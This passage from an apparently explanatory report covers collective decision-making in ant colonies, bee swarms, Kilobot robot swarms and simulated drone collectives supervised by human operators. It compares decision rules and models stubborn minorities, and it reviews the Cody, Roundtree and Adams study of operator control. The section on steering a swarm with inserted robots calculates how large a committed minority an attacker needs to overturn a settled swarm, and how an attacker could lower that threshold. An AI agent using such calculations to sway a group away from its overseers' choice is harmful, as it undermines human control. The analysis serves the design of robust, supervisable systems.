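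Waiting for more evidence is also a slow way to become more accurate, and the drift-diffusion model suggests some faster ones. If n agents pool independent evidence perfectly, the variance of the noise falls from c² to c²/n. Three agents pooling this way with a threshold of 1 have the same 5% error rate as one agent with a threshold of 3, and they decide in 1.8 time units instead of 5.4. Real networks do less well because evidence takes time to spread, but Srivastava and Leonard show that each member's evidence approaches the pooled evidence over time.

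A group can be much more accurate than its members, even when they are poor judges. In a model by Pradhan and colleagues, a single scout picks the better of two nests only 57% of the time, but a majority of 100 independent scouts picks it 90% of the time.

Better evidence can make decisions both faster and more accurate. In the worked example, doubling the drift to 1 while keeping the threshold at 3 cuts errors from 5% to about 0.2% and shortens the decision from 5.4 to 3.0 time units. Acorn ant colonies chose more accurately when the nests differed in more ways, especially in brightness, but their decision time did not change, according to *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*.

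Ants can also gather evidence before they need it. *Improving Decision Speed, Accuracy and Group Cohesion through Early Information Gathering* found that this can make a later move faster and more accurate and help the colony stay together. In the model, it means starting x above zero. With a threshold of 3 and a start at 1, the error rate falls to 1.6% and the mean time to 3.8. An operator who expects an urgent decision could therefore have agents investigate the likely options in advance, though this helps only if the early findings are sound.

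### When the evidence is biased

A higher threshold filters out noise, but it can't correct evidence that points the wrong way. Suppose the worse site looks better than it is, so that the drift is −0.5 instead of 0.5. Raising the threshold from 1 to 3 now increases the error rate from 73% to 95%, even though the group takes longer and reaches stronger agreement.

An operator cannot tell from the decision time whether a group is heading for the right answer or the wrong one, because the formula for the mean decision time gives the same value for A and −A. Support would build up in the same pattern in both cases, so the operator would need evidence from outside the process, such as a separate inspection of the leading option.

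A bias that only partly cancels the true signal mainly makes accurate decisions slower. If it reduces the drift from 0.5 to 0.1, a threshold of 3 gives a 35% error rate. The group can still reach 5% by raising the threshold, but this takes about 25 times as long as it would without the bias, because the time required for a given error rate is proportional to 1/A².

Distance can bias ants in this way. In the model of Pradhan and colleagues, ants on a trail can't pass through one another, and scouts bring recruits to a site at a rate proportional to d(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the trail that scouts occupy. Suppose 57 scouts support a good nest 60 centimetres away and 43 support a worse one 30 centimetres away. If each ant takes up 3 millimetres, the trails have room for 400 and 200 ants, counting both directions. The scouts occupy about 14% of the longer trail and 22% of the shorter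 one, so the worse nest gains recruits 38% faster even though fewer scouts support it.

Real colonies can overcome such a handicap. *Can ant colonies choose a far-and-away better nest* reports experiments in which colonies moved to a better nest even when it was nine times as far away as a poor one. But designers can't assume that artificial agents will do the same. Drone collectives also face environmental bias, a tilt towards options that are easier to find or assess.

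Shared errors limit what numbers can achieve. Fokoué, Babbitt and Levental (2026), in *Decorrelation, Diversity, and Emergent Intelligence*, compare ant colonies with random forests, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. If the errors of any two members have correlation r, the variance of the average of M members, as a fraction of one member's variance, is:

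r + (1 − r)/M

With r = 0.3, ten members reduce the variance to 37%, and a thousand reduce it only to 30%. This limit also applies to agents built on the same language model.

### Where colonies depart from the model

In the drift-diffusion model, the threshold applies to one option's lead over its rival. A scout ant instead responds only to the nestmates she meets at one site, whatever is happening at the other, so two sites can both reach a quorum, a risk that bees reduce with stop signals. *Speed-cohesion trade-offs in collective decision making in ants* (Franks, Richardson and colleagues) therefore treats keeping the colony together as a separate goal from accuracy, and haste can damage both. An operator who lowers a quorum to save time should check whether the group could carry out two decisions at once.

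Ants in the same colony also have different thresholds. A *Temnothorax curvispinosus* ant that has already led a few tandem runs needs fewer nestmates at the site before she starts carrying than one that has led none, according to *Behavioral mechanisms of collective nest-site choice by the ant Temnothorax curvispinosus*.

The model and the ants differ most clearly on hard choices. When two options are similar, the drift is small, so the model predicts a slow decision. With a threshold of 3, reducing the drift from 0.5 to 0.1 lengthens the mean time from 5.4 to 8.7. Sasaki, Stott and Pratt (2019), in *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants*, found that lone ants took longer when two nests were similar, but whole colonies decided faster.

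A race between the sites could explain this. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* (Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik, 2018) found that colonies accept a good nest faster than a poor one even when there is no alternative. If ants build support for each site separately, two good sites give the colony two chances to reach a quorum early. This would not require the ants to compare sites. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (Robinson, Franks and colleagues, 2011) showed in simulations that colonies can choose well if each scout recruits for a site that is good enough and otherwise keeps searching. A quick decision is therefore weak evidence that the chosen site was clearly better than the other.

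Colonies also fall short of the best possible trade-off between speed and accuracy. *Optimal Decision Making with Limited, Imperfect Information* (Adams and Atterbury, 2019) summarises an analysis by Marshall and colleagues in which the ant model reaches that optimum only if individual ants know about all the alternatives, which is unrealistic. One honeybee model reaches it only if scouts switch directly between sites and none remain uncommitted. But most of the scouts that Seeley and Buhrman filmed dancing for losing sites stopped dancing instead of switching.

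Sasaki and Pratt found that single ants outperformed colonies when the choice was easy (reported in Yong, 2013, *Madness of Crowds*). Recruitment can also keep a colony committed to a site after it has become the worse option (Sasaki, Colling and colleagues, *Flexibility of collective decision making during house hunting in Temnothorax ants*). When the difference between two options is obvious, an operator may do better to have one agent examine both than to wait for a larger quorum.

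## Decision rules and stubborn minorities in robot swarms

Engineers can choose the rules that a robot swarm follows, which nobody can do for bees or ants. The choice affects how fast the swarm decides, how often it errs and how much a few members can change the outcome. The two simplest rules, both described in the opening section, are the voter rule, under which a robot copies one random neighbour, and the majority rule, under which it copies the majority of its neighbours.

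Suppose a robot supports A and has five neighbours, three for B and two for A. Under the voter rule, it has a 60% chance of switching to B. Under the majority rule, it switches if it counts only its neighbours' opinions. If it also counts its own, there is a three-three tie, and if it keeps its opinion in a tie, it stays with A until a fourth neighbour supports B.

The majority rule amplifies any existing lead. If 60% of a large swarm supports A, a random neighbour supports A 60% of the time, but a majority of five random robots favours A 68% of the time, and a majority of nine 73%. Leads therefore grow faster under the majority rule than under the voter rule, including leads for the wrong option. According to *Evolution of Collective Decision-Making Mechanisms for Collective Perception* (2023), the voter rule is on average accurate but slow, and the majority rule is fast but less accurate.

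### A hundred robots and two sites

In *Collective decision with 100 Kilobots*, Valentini, Ferrante and colleagues (2016) tested the majority rule on robots 3.3 centimetres wide that move at about a centimetre per second. The robots started in a nest one metre square, with a site on either side. Site A was twice as good as site B, and each initially had the support of half the robots.

Each robot repeatedly visited the site it supported, measured the site's quality from infrared beacons, returned to the nest and broadcast its opinion while moving at random. Robots that supported site A broadcast for about 500 seconds on average, and those that supported site B for half as long. Just before leaving again, a robot collected the opinions of nearby robots, added its own and adopted the majority opinion, or kept its own if there was a tie.

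The researchers ran the swarm ten times with a limit of 5 opinions per robot and ten times with a limit of 25. The robots counted 4.4 and 8.6 opinions on average, because they rarely had 24 neighbours in range. The swarm reached 90% agreement on A after 66 to 80 minutes with the lower limit and after 55 to 69 minutes with the higher one. All 20 runs ended with a large majority for A. Hardly any reached full agreement, probably because some robots broke down or moved too badly to reach the sites, so an overseer who required unanimity would usually not have got a decision.

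The robots showed the gain in speed but not the loss of accuracy, which appears only in the researchers' models. The loss is easiest to understand when each robot counts three opinions, its own and two others. Let a be the share of broadcasting robots that support A. An A-supporter switches if both the others support B, which has probability (1 − a)², and a B-supporter switches if both the others support A, which has probability a². A-supporters broadcast for twice as long, so they reconsider half as often. Gains and losses balance when:

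a(1 − a)² = 2(1 − a)a²

Dividing both sides by a(1 − a) leaves 1 − a = 2a, so the balance point is a = 1/3. A wins if it starts with clearly more support than that, but if it starts with clearly less, B wins despite being half as good. The same calculation gives a balance point of 38% for groups of five and 42% for groups of nine, so A needs more initial support to win when robots listen to more neighbours.

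Under the voter rule, the corresponding terms are a(1 − a) for A's losses and 2(1 − a)a for its gains. The gains are always twice the losses, so a very large swarm moves to the better site even if few robots support it at first, but it does so more slowly than under the majority rule. When Valentini and colleagues simulated the Kilobot experiment under both rules, the majority rule was 1.89 times as fast. It was also just as accurate, because the robots started evenly divided. When the worse site was 99% as good as the better one, the majority rule was up to 20 times as fast. The voter rule was more accurate mostly when fewer than half the robots started out supporting the better site.

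An operator who wants to steer a majority-rule swarm away from the worse site has to raise support for the better one past the balance point, after which the robots win over the rest of the swarm by copying each other. That point is lower when each robot consults fewer neighbours. In the models, swarms also take longest to decide when they start near it, so if a majority-rule swarm is slow to decide, a small correction may change the outcome.

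These models assume that the robots mix well. If A's supporters gather at one end of the nest and B's at the other, each robot hears mostly from its own side and the swarm can deadlock. An operator could see such a deadlock on a map of the robots but not in a count of their opinions. Even with deliberate mixing, the real swarm was about three times slower than the equations predicted, perhaps because the robots got in one another's way.

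An early record of what every agent is doing may also help predict how a swarm's decision will turn out. For *Performance Prediction of Hub-Based Swarms*, Jain, Dwivedi and colleagues (2024) ran 500 simulations in which ten agents with bee-like rules chose between two sites, one twice as good as the other. The agents chose the better site in 348 runs. When the researchers grouped similar snapshots of the swarm, some groups came mostly from runs that ended well and others mostly from runs that ended badly.

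### More copying can correct a biased search

A higher threshold can't correct a search that favours the wrong option, as the previous section showed, but more copying sometimes can. For *Honeybee-like collective decision making in a Kilobot swarm* (2023), March-Pons, Múgica and colleagues programmed 35 Kilobots with a version of List and colleagues' bee model. In this model, λ is how much agents rely on one another instead of searching alone. In each time step, a robot searching alone had a 40% chance of finding the worse site and a 20% chance of finding the better one. Robots advertised the worse site for 7 steps and the better one for 10.

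In five runs with λ = 0, the worse site usually had more support. At λ = 0.3, the two sites were equally likely to lead, and from 0.6 upwards the better site won. The model's equations give the better site 34% of the robots and the worse one 48% when λ = 0. When λ = 0.9, the better site has about 80% and the worse one 9%.

Copying helped because a robot's own search reflected only how easy a site was to find, while the number of robots advertising the site also reflected its quality. An operator can use copying this way only where agents promote better options for longer or more often. Stronger copying also made the swarm slower to settle.

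The robots could receive signals only from others within 7 centimetres, in an arena 40 centimetres across, but they moved while advertising and did nearly as well as if every robot had received signals from every other. In simulations with the robots fixed in place, strong copying helped the better site less. An operator who stops agents from moving between groups may therefore weaken the group's preference for the better option without changing any agent's decision rule.

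This model has no cross-inhibition, so it can get stuck between two equally good sites. *Symmetry breaking in collective decision-making through higher-order interactions* (March-Pons, Pastor-Satorras and Miguel, 2025) shows that recruitment by more than one agent at a time can break the tie. In the paper's model, agents find each option on their own at rate π, a single supporter recruits an uncommitted agent with strength λ₁, and two supporters of the same option together do so with strength λ₂.

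If only single supporters recruit, an option with 60 supporters gets 1.5 times as many recruits as one with 40, which merely preserves its relative lead. Independent discovery then adds equal numbers to both sides and wears the lead away. Joint recruitment grows with the square of support, so the larger camp gets 2.25 times as many recruits from it. At an even split, the equations let a lead grow when:

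λ₂ρ² > 4π

Here ρ is the share of agents committed to either option. With 80% committed and π = 0.05, λ₂ has to exceed about 0.31. If λ₂ = 0, the condition always fails, no matter how strong one-to-one recruitment is.

March-Pons and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations of about 2,000 agents, some on random networks and some on a network built from face-to-face contacts in a high school, but nobody has shown it in robots. When joint recruitment was strong enough, the simulated groups shifted from deadlock to a decision abruptly rather than gradually, which would give an operator less warning.

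### Robots that never change their minds

So far, every robot has been able to change its opinion. A committed minority keeps promoting one option and never switches, whether because of a fault, an attack or an overseer's instructions. Under the voter rule with two equally good options, if one robot out of 100 always supports B and none is committed to A, expected support for A falls by about 1% each time the robots update. If they update every 30 seconds, that support halves in about 35 minutes, or in under nine minutes with four robots committed to B.

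Stubborn robots on both sides can stop the swarm from deciding at all. Reina, Zakir and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities*, compared the voter rule with cross-inhibition in a swarm of 100 Kilobots. Under their version of cross-inhibition, a robot that hears from a supporter of the rival option gives up its opinion, and it adopts a new one only when it next hears from a committed robot. The options were equally good, the swarm started evenly divided, and each run lasted an hour:

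| Rule | Stubborn robots | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voter | 2 for each option | Undecided most of the time, with brief, unstable agreement |
| Voter | 10 for each option | No agreement |
| Cross-inhibition | 10 for each option | Quick and lasting agreement |
| Cross-inhibition | 15 for each option | Large majorities that reversed more than once |

Each row is a single run, but the results match the theory. Let a and b be the shares of persuadable robots that support A and B, n the share with no opinion, and z the share of stubborn robots on each side. Under cross-inhibition:

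da/dt = n(a + z) − a(b + z)

db/dt = n(b + z) − b(a + z)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the change in A's lead, D = a − b:

dD/dt = D(n − z)

Under the voter rule, the same subtraction gives dD/dt = −2zD, so any lead shrinks if each side has at least one stubborn robot. With cross-inhibition, a lead grows whenever the robots without an opinion outnumber the stubborn robots on one side.

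When the swarm is evenly split, a, b and n each equal (1 − 2z)/3. This exceeds z only if z is below 20%, so cross-inhibition breaks the deadlock as long as stubborn robots make up less than 40% of the swarm in total. With 10 stubborn robots on each side, the winner in the equations settles at about 79% support, counting its stubborn robots. With 15 on each side, it settles at about 66%, which leaves less margin against the chance swings that reversed the decision in the last run. A designer who expects stubborn members therefore shouldn't set a quorum of 80%.

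Robots that occasionally change their opinion without copying another robot have a similar effect. Under the voter rule, the swarm no longer reaches agreement once it has more than 1/σ robots, where σ is the rate of these independent changes relative to the rate of copying. At σ = 0.005, the limit is 200 robots. So a test with 50 robots could show agreement that a swarm of 1,000 running the same program would never reach.

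As in the bee model, cross-inhibition can keep a group on the worse option, almost indefinitely when the two options are close in quality. The voter rule with quality-weighted broadcasting, by contrast, can recover from an early mistake. Reina and colleagues argue that cross-inhibition's persistence is often acceptable because choosing the second best of two similar options loses little. It is harder to accept if the measured difference is small but the real one is serious, as when one option has a defect that few robots can detect.

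They also found that a moderate number of stubborn robots, split equally between the two options, can improve the choice. Some of these robots always favor the better option, so the swarm can't settle permanently on the worse one, as it could if all the stubborn robots were removed.

### Steering a swarm with inserted robots

An overseer could insert robots that always promote the right option, but an attacker could do the same for a harmful one. Under both the voter rule and cross-inhibition, the swarm responds to these robots in the same way, so a swarm that resists an attacker also resists an overseer. Reina and colleagues always divided the stubborn robots equally between the options, but the same equations can give the number needed to sway the swarm when they all support one option.

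Suppose the swarm has settled on A, and a share z of all the robots is committed to an equally good B. Let w be B's total support, stubborn robots included. Under cross-inhibition, A's support holds steady when n = w, which leaves a = 1 − 2w. B's support holds steady when w² = a(w − z). Combining the two gives:

3w² − (1 + 2z)w + z = 0

This equation has a solution only while z is below about 13.4%. Beyond that, the majority for A collapses and the swarm goes over to B. The same method, applied to other cases, gives these thresholds for a large, well-mixed swarm:

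| Rule | Quality of the stubborn robots' option | Share needed to overturn a settled swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Voter | Equal | A single robot, given enough time |
| Majority of three | Equal | 17% |
| Cross-inhibition | Equal | 13% |
| Cross-inhibition | Twice as good | 5% |
| Cross-inhibition | Half as good | 30% |

An overseer would have to add 16 stubborn robots to move a cross-inhibiting swarm of 100 robots to an equally good option, whereas under the voter rule one would eventually be enough. The designer accepts the overseer's loss of control in exchange for protection against attackers.

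The last two rows suggest a way to limit the loss. If robots broadcast more often for better options, a stubborn minority favoring the better option needs far fewer members than one favoring the worse option. But this holds only if the stubborn robots follow the same broadcasting rule. An attacker could make them promote the worse option as often as honest robots promote the better one, lowering the threshold from 30% to about 18%. Limiting how often any robot may broadcast would stop an attacker from lowering it much further.

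These thresholds apply to a swarm that has already settled on an option. While support is still evenly split between the options, a much smaller minority that favors one of them can decide the outcome, so robots inserted by an overseer or an attacker have the most influence when they arrive early.

### One setting for the whole group

An overseer can also leave the membership alone and change how strongly agents influence one another. The design by Gray and colleagues, whose agents come to weigh one another's opinions more heavily, has a single setting for this, u. Agent i has an opinion xᵢ, which is positive if it favours A, negative if it favours B and zero if it is undecided. When every agent hears every other, its opinion changes according to:

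dxᵢ/dt = −(N − 1)xᵢ + u·ΣS(xⱼ) + βᵢ

Here N is the number of agents. The first term pulls the agent back towards indecision. The second adds up the other agents' opinions, and the function S limits how much any single strong opinion counts. The last term, βᵢ, is the agent's own information or preference.

If no agent has a preference, the agents' opinions converge to a common value y, which follows:

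dy/dt = (N − 1)(−y + u·S(y))

For weak opinions, S(y) is almost equal to y, so the right-hand side is close to (N − 1)(u − 1)y. Any opinion therefore fades back to indecision when u is below 1, while even a slight lean grows until the whole group favours one option when u is above 1. If S is the hyperbolic tangent, a group with u = 0.9 settles at y = 0, and one with u = 1.2 settles at about y = 0.79 or y = −0.79. An operator can make the group choose by raising u above 1, without telling it which option to take.

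The group is most sensitive near the critical value, where a slight overall preference is enough to determine the choice. How much an agent's preference counts there depends on how many agents in the network listen to it and how influential those agents are. In one 12-agent example, the group leaned towards the preference of the smaller of two camps because that camp's members were better connected. An overseer with few agents to insert should therefore consider where to connect them. An observer who counts supporters without looking at the network may predict the wrong outcome.

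Once the group has decided, only a large change in the agents' preferences reverses the decision while u stays the same, as with a settled bee swarm. An operator could also reopen a bad decision by lowering u, giving the agents better information and then raising u again. In the model, when the agents have no preferences and u is 1 or less, the group returns to indecision from any starting point. This method works only if the group hasn't yet acted on its choice, and the evidence for it consists of proofs and simulations.

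When Gray and colleagues slowly raised u in a group without preferences, the agents stayed undecided for some time after u had passed the critical value, then moved to a decision. An operator who sees no response and keeps raising u may take it well past the value at which the group would have decided anyway.

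## One operator supervising four drone collectives

In *Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection*, Cody, Roundtree and Adams (2020) tested whether ordinary volunteers could change a group's decision while the group was still deciding. In the earlier examples, the people who changed decisions were mostly biologists altering nest boxes or theorists altering equations. Here, 28 volunteer operators each supervised four simulated collectives of 200 drones. Each collective had to find the best site within 500 metres of its hub, where its drones gathered and exchanged information, and then move the hub there.

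The journal version, *Human-Collective Collaborative Target Selection* (2021), says future operators might do such work in disaster response or military engagements. They would often have poor contact with the drones. Yet Cody's dissertation, *Discrete Consensus Decisions in Human-Collective Teams*, points out that most research on people and swarms assumes the operator knows almost everything about the swarm and can reach every member. In this experiment, the operators could communicate only with the hubs.

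Each collective started with four sites around it, at distances of 150, 250 or 350 metres. Each site had a value between 0.7 and 1.0, which a drone inspecting the site estimated with a 10% error. A decision was easy if the best site was the closest and difficult if it was the farthest. After moving to a site, a collective chose again from there.

### Why the nearest site tends to win

In this experiment, environmental bias came from distance, which made some sites harder to find and assess than others. The bias was strong in M1, the first of the three models that controlled the drones. M1 adapts the bee-derived rules for artificial agents in *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making* (Reina, Valentini and colleagues, 2015). Drones discover and abandon sites, and recruit and inhibit other drones, much as in the bee model. All four rates depend on the site's value.

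Distance affects M1 in two ways. The chance that an exploring drone discovers a site rises with the site's value but falls with its distance d, in proportion to:

e^(−ξd)/d

Cody and colleagues estimated the constant ξ from 50 simulated searches. Dividing by the distance d already makes a site at 350 metres 2.3 times as hard to discover as one at 150 metres, and the exponential widens the gap. The best site was worth at most 1.43 times as much as the worst, which isn't enough to offset that gap.

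Distance also affects how often a site's supporters can recruit, because they recruit only at the hub. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour makes the round trip to a site 350 metres away in 42 seconds, and to a site 150 metres away in 18 seconds. The nearer site's supporters therefore return more than twice as often and win more recruits, who then also make the shorter trip.

Reina and colleagues had largely avoided this second effect. Their agents returned to the hub with the same probability wherever their site was, so travel time hardly mattered, and the remaining bias came mainly from agents discovering the nearer site sooner. In one test, their 500 simulated agents favoured a site worth 1.0 at 2.5 metres over one worth 0.7 at 1.5 metres. In M1, the probability of returning depends on the length of the trip, so two groups that seem to follow the same rules can differ greatly in bias.

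Tests can easily miss the problem. *A Geometry-Sensitive Quorum Sensing Algorithm for the Best-of-N Site Selection Problem* (2022) points out that researchers have tested many site-selection models only with sites at equal distances. Two years later, Leaf and Adams found in *The effect of uneven and obstructed site layouts in best-of-N* that existing experiments still had not explicitly examined how site layout affects a collective's performance.

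Real ants cope much better than M1, usually choosing a better nest even when it is nine times as far away. In *Can ant colonies choose a far-and-away better nest*, 14 of 15 colonies took the nearer of two equally poor nests, so distance mattered mainly when the farther nest was no better. The simplest explanation for choosing distant nests is that scouts that have found only a poor nest are more likely to look elsewhere, even after the move has begun. About two-thirds of the colonies that reached the better nest had first carried some ants or brood into the poor one. A collective running M1 cannot switch like this, because its drones stop deliberating once they commit.

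### Two corrections and a model without deliberation

The second model, M2, adds two corrections for distance. One is a delay. A drone that returns from a nearby site has to wait at the hub before it can recruit, although supporters of rival sites can still inhibit it while it waits. After a repeat visit, the average wait is:

(τmax − τ)/v

Here τ is the round trip to the drone's site, τmax is the round trip to the farthest possible site, and v is the value of the drone's site. If the farthest site is 350 metres away, a drone supporting a site 150 metres away waits 24 seconds when the site has a value of 1.0 and 34 seconds when it has a value of 0.7. A drone has a similar delay after it first discovers a site.

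The other correction makes supporters of distant sites try to recruit and inhibit more often, in proportion to distance, so supporters of a site at 350 metres try 2.3 times as often as supporters of one at 150 metres. Ants do something similar. In *Migration control*, O'Shea-Wheller, Sendova-Franks and Franks (2016) gave ten colonies a new nest 10 centimetres away and another ten a nest 30 centimetres away. The colonies with the more distant nest made more tandem runs per ant, probably because fewer ants found it on their own and the colony needed more recruits to reach a quorum.

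M2 could in principle overcorrect. Suppose a site 150 metres away is worth 1.0 and one 350 metres away is worth 0.7. If both have the same number of supporters at the hub, the distant site's extra signalling gives it a recruiting strength of 0.7 × 2.3 = 1.6, compared with 1.0 for the nearer site. But the nearer site is still easier to discover, and without a human M2 was right in 76.7% of easy decisions, compared with 70.5% for M1. The correction works only because the designers knew that distance caused the bias and gave the drones a way to allow for it.

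In the third model, M3, the drones could not recruit or inhibit one another, so the collective did not deliberate. The drones explored and reported what they found, and the operator had to build up support for a site and then order the move. M3 therefore showed how well people could do if they made the decisions themselves.

### What the three commands did

Operators had the same three commands under every model. "Investigate" moved ten uncommitted drones, 5% of a collective, to the supporters of a chosen site, and the operator could repeat it to add more. Under M1 and M2, these drones could recruit others, but they could also abandon the site, either on their own or when supporters of rival sites inhibited them.

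The "Abandon" command returned a site's supporters at the hub to the uncommitted state. A single command made the collective ignore the site until it had made its decision, unless the operator cancelled the command. Using the command resembles removing a scout bee before she can advertise a site, except that the operator could undo it.

"Decide" committed two drones, 1% of the collective, to a site that at least 30% of the drones already favoured. Those two could lead the other 198 to commit because any deliberating drone that interacts with a committed drone at the hub commits as well. Otherwise, the quorum rule requires a drone to receive 15 messages in a row supporting the same site before it commits. If 80% of messages support a site, 15 in a row will all support it only 3.5% of the time, and even at 90%, only 21% of the time.

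A simple calculation shows how fast this spreads. Let c be the committed share of the collective, and suppose that each committed drone meets one random drone per unit of time and converts it if it is still deliberating. Then:

dc/dt = c(1 − c)

Going from 1% to 99% takes 2·ln 99, or about 9.2 units of time. Starting with 20 drones instead of two would shorten this only to 6.8. The spread would be slower in the experiment, because drones out at the sites have to return first. Still, the operator gains little by committing more drones at the start.

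The stubborn robots in the previous section had to make up about 13% of a cross-inhibiting swarm to overturn its choice of an equally good option, because the other robots kept winning supporters back. Committed drones can't be won back, so two are enough. In effect, the command lowers the quorum from near unanimity to 30% for whichever site the operator picks. The operator can't use it to impose a site that the drones have ignored, but up to three sites can have 30% support at once, so the operator may have several to choose from.

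### Results for difficult decisions

Cody and colleagues first ran M1 and M2 without a human, ten times on each of 28 trials. Each of the 28 operators then completed a 20-minute trial with each model, which included 12 decisions. These are the results when the best site was the farthest away:

| Model | Correct without a human | Correct with a human | Mean minutes without | Mean minutes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
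| M1, original rules | 6.8% | 56.3% | 3.20 | 4.22 |
| M2, corrected for distance | 64.0% | 81.4% | 5.77 | 4.67 |
| M3, no deliberation | – | 88.5% | – | 6.24 |

The times include the flight to the chosen site, but this explains little of the difference, because flying 350 metres takes only 12 seconds longer than flying 150 metres.

On its own, M1 did much worse than choosing among the four sites at random, which would be right 25% of the time. It often settled quickly on a poor site nearby even after its drones had found the best one. Anthropic's groups of four agents failed in a similar way. A member had the decisive information, but it did not determine the group's choice, so more searching would not have fixed either failure.

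Correcting M1's rules raised the success rate by 57 percentage points, while adding an operator to the uncorrected rules raised it by 49. Cody and colleagues describe the corrected rules alone (M2) and M1 with an operator as similar, but report no test of whether M2 was better. The safest reading is that the corrected rules did at least about as well as the original rules with an operator. They required no operator attention, but took a minute and a half longer per decision.

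The paper's summary lists M2 without a human as "57% more accurate" than M1, and as 25% more accurate when both had operators. These figures are percentage-point differences, which are easy to misread as relative gains. M2 alone was right more than nine times as often as M1 alone, and about 1.4 times as often when both had operators.

Operators improved both models, but slowed M1 down and sped M2 up. With M1, they had to hold the collective back from a nearby site while support for a better one grew. With M2, the collective was usually already heading for a good site, so they could end the deliberation early. M2 became more accurate as well as faster, which the drift-diffusion model predicts when a group gets better evidence rather than a lower threshold.

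M2 with an operator was also about 94 seconds faster per decision than M3, where the operator did all the deciding. Its success rate was seven points lower. That difference was not statistically significant, but with roughly 150 difficult decisions per model, the true difference could plausibly be anything from one point in M2's favour to 15 in M3's. Cody and colleagues treated each decision as independent in their tests, although each operator made several, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger. An organisation for which a wrong choice would have serious consequences might still prefer M3.

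With an operator, the choice of model hardly affected accuracy on easy decisions. Success rates were 95.3% for M1, 94.4% for M2 and 95.9% for M3, but decisions took 2.1, 3.4 and 4.7 minutes respectively. M1 is the best of the three if the best option is always easy to reach. For an operator who doesn't know that in advance, M2 protects against bias but adds over a minute to each easy decision.

### What the operators had to do

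Operators issued an average of 0.57 commands per minute for each decision with M1, 0.66 with M2 and 1.33 with M3. For difficult decisions, that comes to roughly two commands per decision with M1, three with M2 and seven to eight with M3. If all four collectives were deciding at once, an operator would issue a command about every 11 seconds with M3 and every 23 seconds with M2.

Cody and colleagues also counted interventions, in which an operator ordered a collective to abandon a site that already had at least 10% support. Over 12 decisions, operators intervened an average of 4.79 times with M1, 2.21 times with M2 and 5.00 times with M3. With M1 and M2, operators were rejecting sites that the collective was starting to favour, and correcting the rules more than halved how often they did so. M3's drones could not recruit one another, so operators using it may often have been reversing their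 own earlier commands instead. The number of interventions with M3 ranged from 0 to 18 per operator.

With M1, success in difficult decisions was strongly correlated with how often the operator issued commands (0.58), and with how often they issued "investigate" commands in particular (0.62). Operators who scored higher on a test of mentally rotating objects also did better with M1 (a correlation of 0.36). Neither the rate of commands nor the rotation score made a clear difference with M2. These correlations don't prove that more commands caused better decisions, but they suggest that M1 needs a skilled and attentive operator, while M2 can work with a distracted one.

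The operators were also better at anticipating M2. During each trial, Cody and colleagues asked them to predict things such as which collective would decide next. The operators answered 90% of these questions correctly with M2, 79% with M1 and 77% with M3. M1 may have changed too quickly for them to keep up, and they may have been too busy issuing commands with M3.

Operators reported more mental demand and time pressure with M1 and M2 than with M3, even though M3 required about twice as many commands. A likely reason is that a collective running M1 or M2 would choose a site whether or not the operator was ready, while one running M3 waited. Counting commands therefore underestimates how demanding it is to supervise an autonomous group.

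Operators also had trouble telling the good rules from the bad ones. In a final ranking of the three models, they placed M1 and M2 equally for responsiveness, performance and ease of understanding, despite the 25-point difference in success on difficult decisions. Straight after each trial, they rated M2 only slightly higher than M1 for performance, at 5.5 versus 5.1 out of 7. An organisation that relied on its operators to report a biased decision process might never hear about it. The same researchers later studied whether better displays help, but measuring accuracy on decisions with known answers is a more direct check.

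### How far the result carries

The drones were simulated and unusually capable. They flew at a constant 60 kilometres an hour for at least an hour, whereas many commercial drones could fly for only about 25 minutes, and they could exchange messages over 30 metres. In practice, drones would drop out to recharge and messages would go missing. In *Measuring Resilience in Collective Robotic Algorithms*, Leaf and Adams (2022) tested two best-of-n algorithms in collectives whose size changed. Both algorithms coped well with the change, but this resilience was not matched by good overall performance, so a collective that survives the loss of many drones may still choose badly.

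The operators came from Vanderbilt University and the surrounding area. All but four were under about 30, and they had five minutes of training with each model. Experienced operators might make up for M1's faults more often, which would weaken the case for correcting the rules first. They might also have more to lose from a wrong choice than these volunteers, and so hesitate longer before cutting a deliberation short.

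Operators always used M3 last, after 40 minutes on the same task with the other two models. Half used M1 before M2 and half did the reverse, so practice should not have favoured either of those, but it probably helped M3. If so, practice accounts for part of M3's seven-point lead over M2, and operators new to the task would have taken even longer with M3. Practice may also explain some of the lower demand that operators reported with M3. Tiredness would have worked in the opposite direction, but nobody measured either effect.

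The most serious limitation is that the operators could see roughly which site was best. The map showed each discovered site in green, with brighter shades for sites the drones currently rated higher. To correct a collective, an operator only had to compare shades and support the brightest site in range. Distance distorted how many drones supported each site, but not their estimates of its value. If the drones had consistently overrated a site, it would have appeared bright on the map, and neither the operator nor M2's corrections would have revealed the error.

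If the drones' estimates are good enough to guide a person, software at the hub could also use them to rank the sites and issue the same three commands. Cody and colleagues did not test such a program, so their experiment cannot show how much the operators' judgement contributed beyond what any person or program could have read from the map.

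## When to intervene and how strongly

With the distance-biased rules in the drone experiment, operators who issued more commands tended to make better decisions. In other groups, a new command can do harm if it arrives while the agents are still responding to the last one. Such a group performs better if the operator leaves it alone for a while, an effect researchers call neglect benevolence. By contrast, they usually assume that a robot working independently performs worse the longer its operator ignores it.

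### Letting the last command take effect

In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people steered 40 simulated robots around a 100-metre square in search of targets. The robots' sense of direction was unreliable, so each one interpreted a broadcast heading differently. Every two seconds, each robot averaged its heading with those of its neighbours, which gradually aligned them. A new command brought the errors back, because every robot had to interpret a heading again.

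Suppose a command leaves the robots' headings spread over 40°, each two-second round of averaging halves the spread, and the swarm moves as one once the spread falls to 5°. The swarm then settles in three rounds, or six seconds. If an impatient operator repeats the command after four seconds, the spread goes from 10° back to 40°, and the swarm takes ten seconds to settle instead of six. If the operator repeats it every four seconds, the swarm never settles.

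Each person did the task under three conditions. In two of them, commands took ten seconds to reach the robots and the robots' positions took another ten to reach the screen. In one of those two, the display also predicted where the robots would be when the next command took effect.

| Condition | Commands given | Connectivity of the swarm | Targets found, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
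| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with predictive display | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

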